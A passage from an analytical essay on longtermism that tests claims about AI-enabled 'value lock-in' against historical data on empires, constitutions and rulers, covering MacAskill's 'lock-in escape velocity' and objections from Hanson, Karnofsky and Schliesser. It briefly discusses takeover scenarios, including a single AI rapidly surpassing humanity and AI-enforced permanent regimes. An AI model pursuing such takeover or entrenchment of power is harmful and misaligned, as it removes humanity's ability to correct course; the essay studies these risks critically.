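Arbesman's empires had a 1 in 220 chance of ending each year. An order with an even chance of lasting a million years would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 6,500 times lower. At the empires' rate, the chance of lasting a million years would be about one in 10 to the power of 1,974.

If the causes that end empires act independently, their yearly risks add up, so AI would have to remove about 99.985 per cent of the total risk to give an empire an even chance of lasting a million years. Suppose it removed every cause except one that had accounted for a hundredth of past endings. The average life of an empire would rise from 220 years to 22,000, more than four times as long as states have existed, but its chance of lasting a million years would still be less than one in a billion billion. Sceptics could therefore be right to doubt that AI-backed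 tyrannies would last millions of years, but wrong to think they would be no more durable than earlier ones.

That calculation treats the risk as known. Someone could instead be 90 per cent sure that an AGI-backed order would face the same risk as Arbesman's empires, and give a 10 per cent chance to a risk of one in 10 million a year. The chance of lasting a million years would then be about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Over such periods, the average historical risk matters less than how confidently we can rule out a tiny one. Tarsney similarly finds that the expected-value case for longtermism becomes more robust when he allows for uncertainty about his rate *r*, but it may depend on small probabilities of enormous results, which many people distrust as a basis for decisions.

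### Lock-in escape velocity

An order could start with a much higher risk of ending and still last if that risk kept falling. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he adds that bad lock-in could happen this way without anyone starting with a long-term plan. A group might first secure only its own position, and later begin to fix particular laws or values.

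MacAskill does not put a number on "very likely". If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years (10 × (2¹⁷ − 1)). With a 90 per cent chance of success in each period, the chance of surviving all 17 is 0.9¹⁷, or 17 per cent. This result depends heavily on the chance assumed for each period.

| Chance of surviving each period | Chance of surviving all 17 periods, about 1.3 million years |
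|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 84 per cent |

If the order has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of lasting 27 periods, or 1.3 billion years, is about 6 per cent, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. To have a real chance of lasting forever, the order must become less likely to fail from one period to the next, even though each period is twice as long as the last. If the chance of failure began at 10 per cent and halved every period, the order would have an 81 per cent chance of never ending.

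Even the steady version requires the yearly risk to fall from about 1 per cent in the first decade to about 0.00002 per cent in the seventeenth period. Some historical orders did become safer early on, including Clarke's revolutionary governments and Sandberg's dictators, but the dictators' risk later rose again.

The risk of ending does not keep falling as fast as MacAskill's example requires in any of the collections of states, constitutions or rulers in earlier sections. Constitutions come closest. By Elkins and colleagues' figures, a constitution that has lasted 18 years has about a 38 per cent chance of reaching 50, compared with 89 per cent under the 90 per cent pattern. The risk stayed level for Arbesman's empires and rose for two centuries for Scheffer's states.

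MacAskill's historical examples concern only the early steps. He cites the crusade against the Cathars, the religious persecutions of Mary I and Elizabeth I, and the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot to show that powerful people will try to entrench themselves. Catharism died out and Elizabeth's settlement still stands, but what Mary, Hitler and Pol Pot imposed was gone within twelve years, and Stalin's mass terror ended with his death. These cases are good evidence for his claim that rulers who have secured power for a while will try to keep it for longer, but poor evidence that they will succeed.

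He also suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have achieved escape velocity. Their liberal values have survived in modified form since the eighteenth century, and could last far longer if the country developed superintelligence first and built those values into institutions enforced by AI. But the values would then have lasted because of AI, since nothing before it guaranteed that they would survive so long.

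### Takeover and competition

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that MacAskill's book merges two different processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any departure from them. In the second, nobody takes over, but competition among many groups gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common.

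Hanson doubts the first process. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but programmers constantly alter it, and it stops working properly if left alone. He thinks the only scenario in the book that might lead to a takeover is a single AI very quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. He also thinks that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

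Firms and nations are only partly comparable to an institution run by AI, because their members die and are succeeded by people with other ideas, which an AI institution could avoid. Software is an even weaker comparison, because an institution that controlled its surroundings and could reload an original copy would have a remedy that most programmers lack. But Hanson is right that immortality alone does not produce stable values, and MacAskill's later essay treats immortality as one mechanism among several.

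Past reversals bear mainly on lock-in by takeover, because a takeover resembles an empire, with rulers whom somebody can overthrow. Competition has no ruler, and its results are more like the spread of farming, which has lasted because those who gave it up would have lost too much. Karnofsky likewise separates a future in which governments lock in whatever they choose from one in which competition fills the galaxy with ambitious and aggressive beings that do little but strive for resources. A third possibility is a future that remains open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it open.

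Karnofsky is less sure of lock-in than his examples suggest. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and is "far from confident" in his reasoning. Competition might end if whoever first developed advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend, or it might never end. He thinks most of his case for this century's importance survives without lock-in, because this century could still be the last chance to influence the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

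### Whether societies harden with age

MacAskill's book compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. His main example is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when many philosophies competed. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, Chinese culture was much harder to change. He thinks the world is now in a similar period of competition, and that AI could end it.

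Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that MacAskill gives no measure of how plastic a society is, and that his book elsewhere describes the modern world as culturally homogeneous. The Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, so Schliesser suggests that rival centres of power, rather than the youth of the culture, kept ideas diverse. He also denies that technology naturally makes values uniform, since writing preserved old ideas for thousands of years but also let people express many more ideas.

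The lack of a measure of hardening is a serious gap, because a long quiet period can look like hardening. The United States and China had both hardened in some sense, but not permanently. The United States ratified no constitutional amendment between 1804 and 1865, and an observer in 1860 could have concluded that the constitution had become fixed. The country then ratified three amendments between 1865 and 1870, after a civil war. China's government abolished the examinations in the Confucian classics in 1905, and the monarchy fell seven years later.

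Schliesser's objection to the AI part of the argument is less convincing. Finnveden and colleagues describe most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up a permanent institution, which Schliesser regards as a utopian hope for world peace. That scenario does require great powers to cooperate, but one country or alliance could also gain control through war or, as MacAskill expects, a large lead in AI.

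### Good institutions and warnings

Any doubt that past reversals cast on AI's ability to entrench a tyranny also applies to its ability to entrench a bill of rights. MacAskill calls it a lock-in paradox that we must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He wants to preserve a variety of values and give humanity time to debate them, for many centuries if necessary. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition in this way could itself take over.

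Schliesser also quotes and objects to a passage in which MacAskill writes that if lock-in is unavoidable, we should favour "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values, though MacAskill would rather remove the risk altogether. Schliesser argues that the many people with closed-minded or cautious values would find such a programme repugnant and resist it. American Prohibition, which millions of people ignored, is a warning of such resistance.

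MacAskill's later proposal requires less at the start. The leading AI country might pause frontier development for a month, and those in charge could extend the pause if they needed more time. A constitutional convention of all countries might adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Some measures meant to be temporary have lasted, including Britain's income tax and the Korean armistice line, but both lasted because powerful people would have lost by ending them. A country that paused AI development, by contrast, would be under pressure to resume before its rivals caught up.

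Warnings that an outcome would be irreversible are also claims of permanence, and some have been wrong. For example, Kirkpatrick's mistaken claim about communist regimes helped to justify American support for right-wing dictators. A mistaken warning about AI could also do harm. MacAskill notes that fear of someone else's lock-in could lead competitors to neglect safety or use military force to get there first.

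On the other hand, ignoring a correct warning could do far more harm than heeding a mistaken one, because people can recover from a mistake about something that proves temporary. Nobody can count all the correct warnings either, because when people heed a warning and prevent the outcome, nobody finds out whether it would have been permanent.
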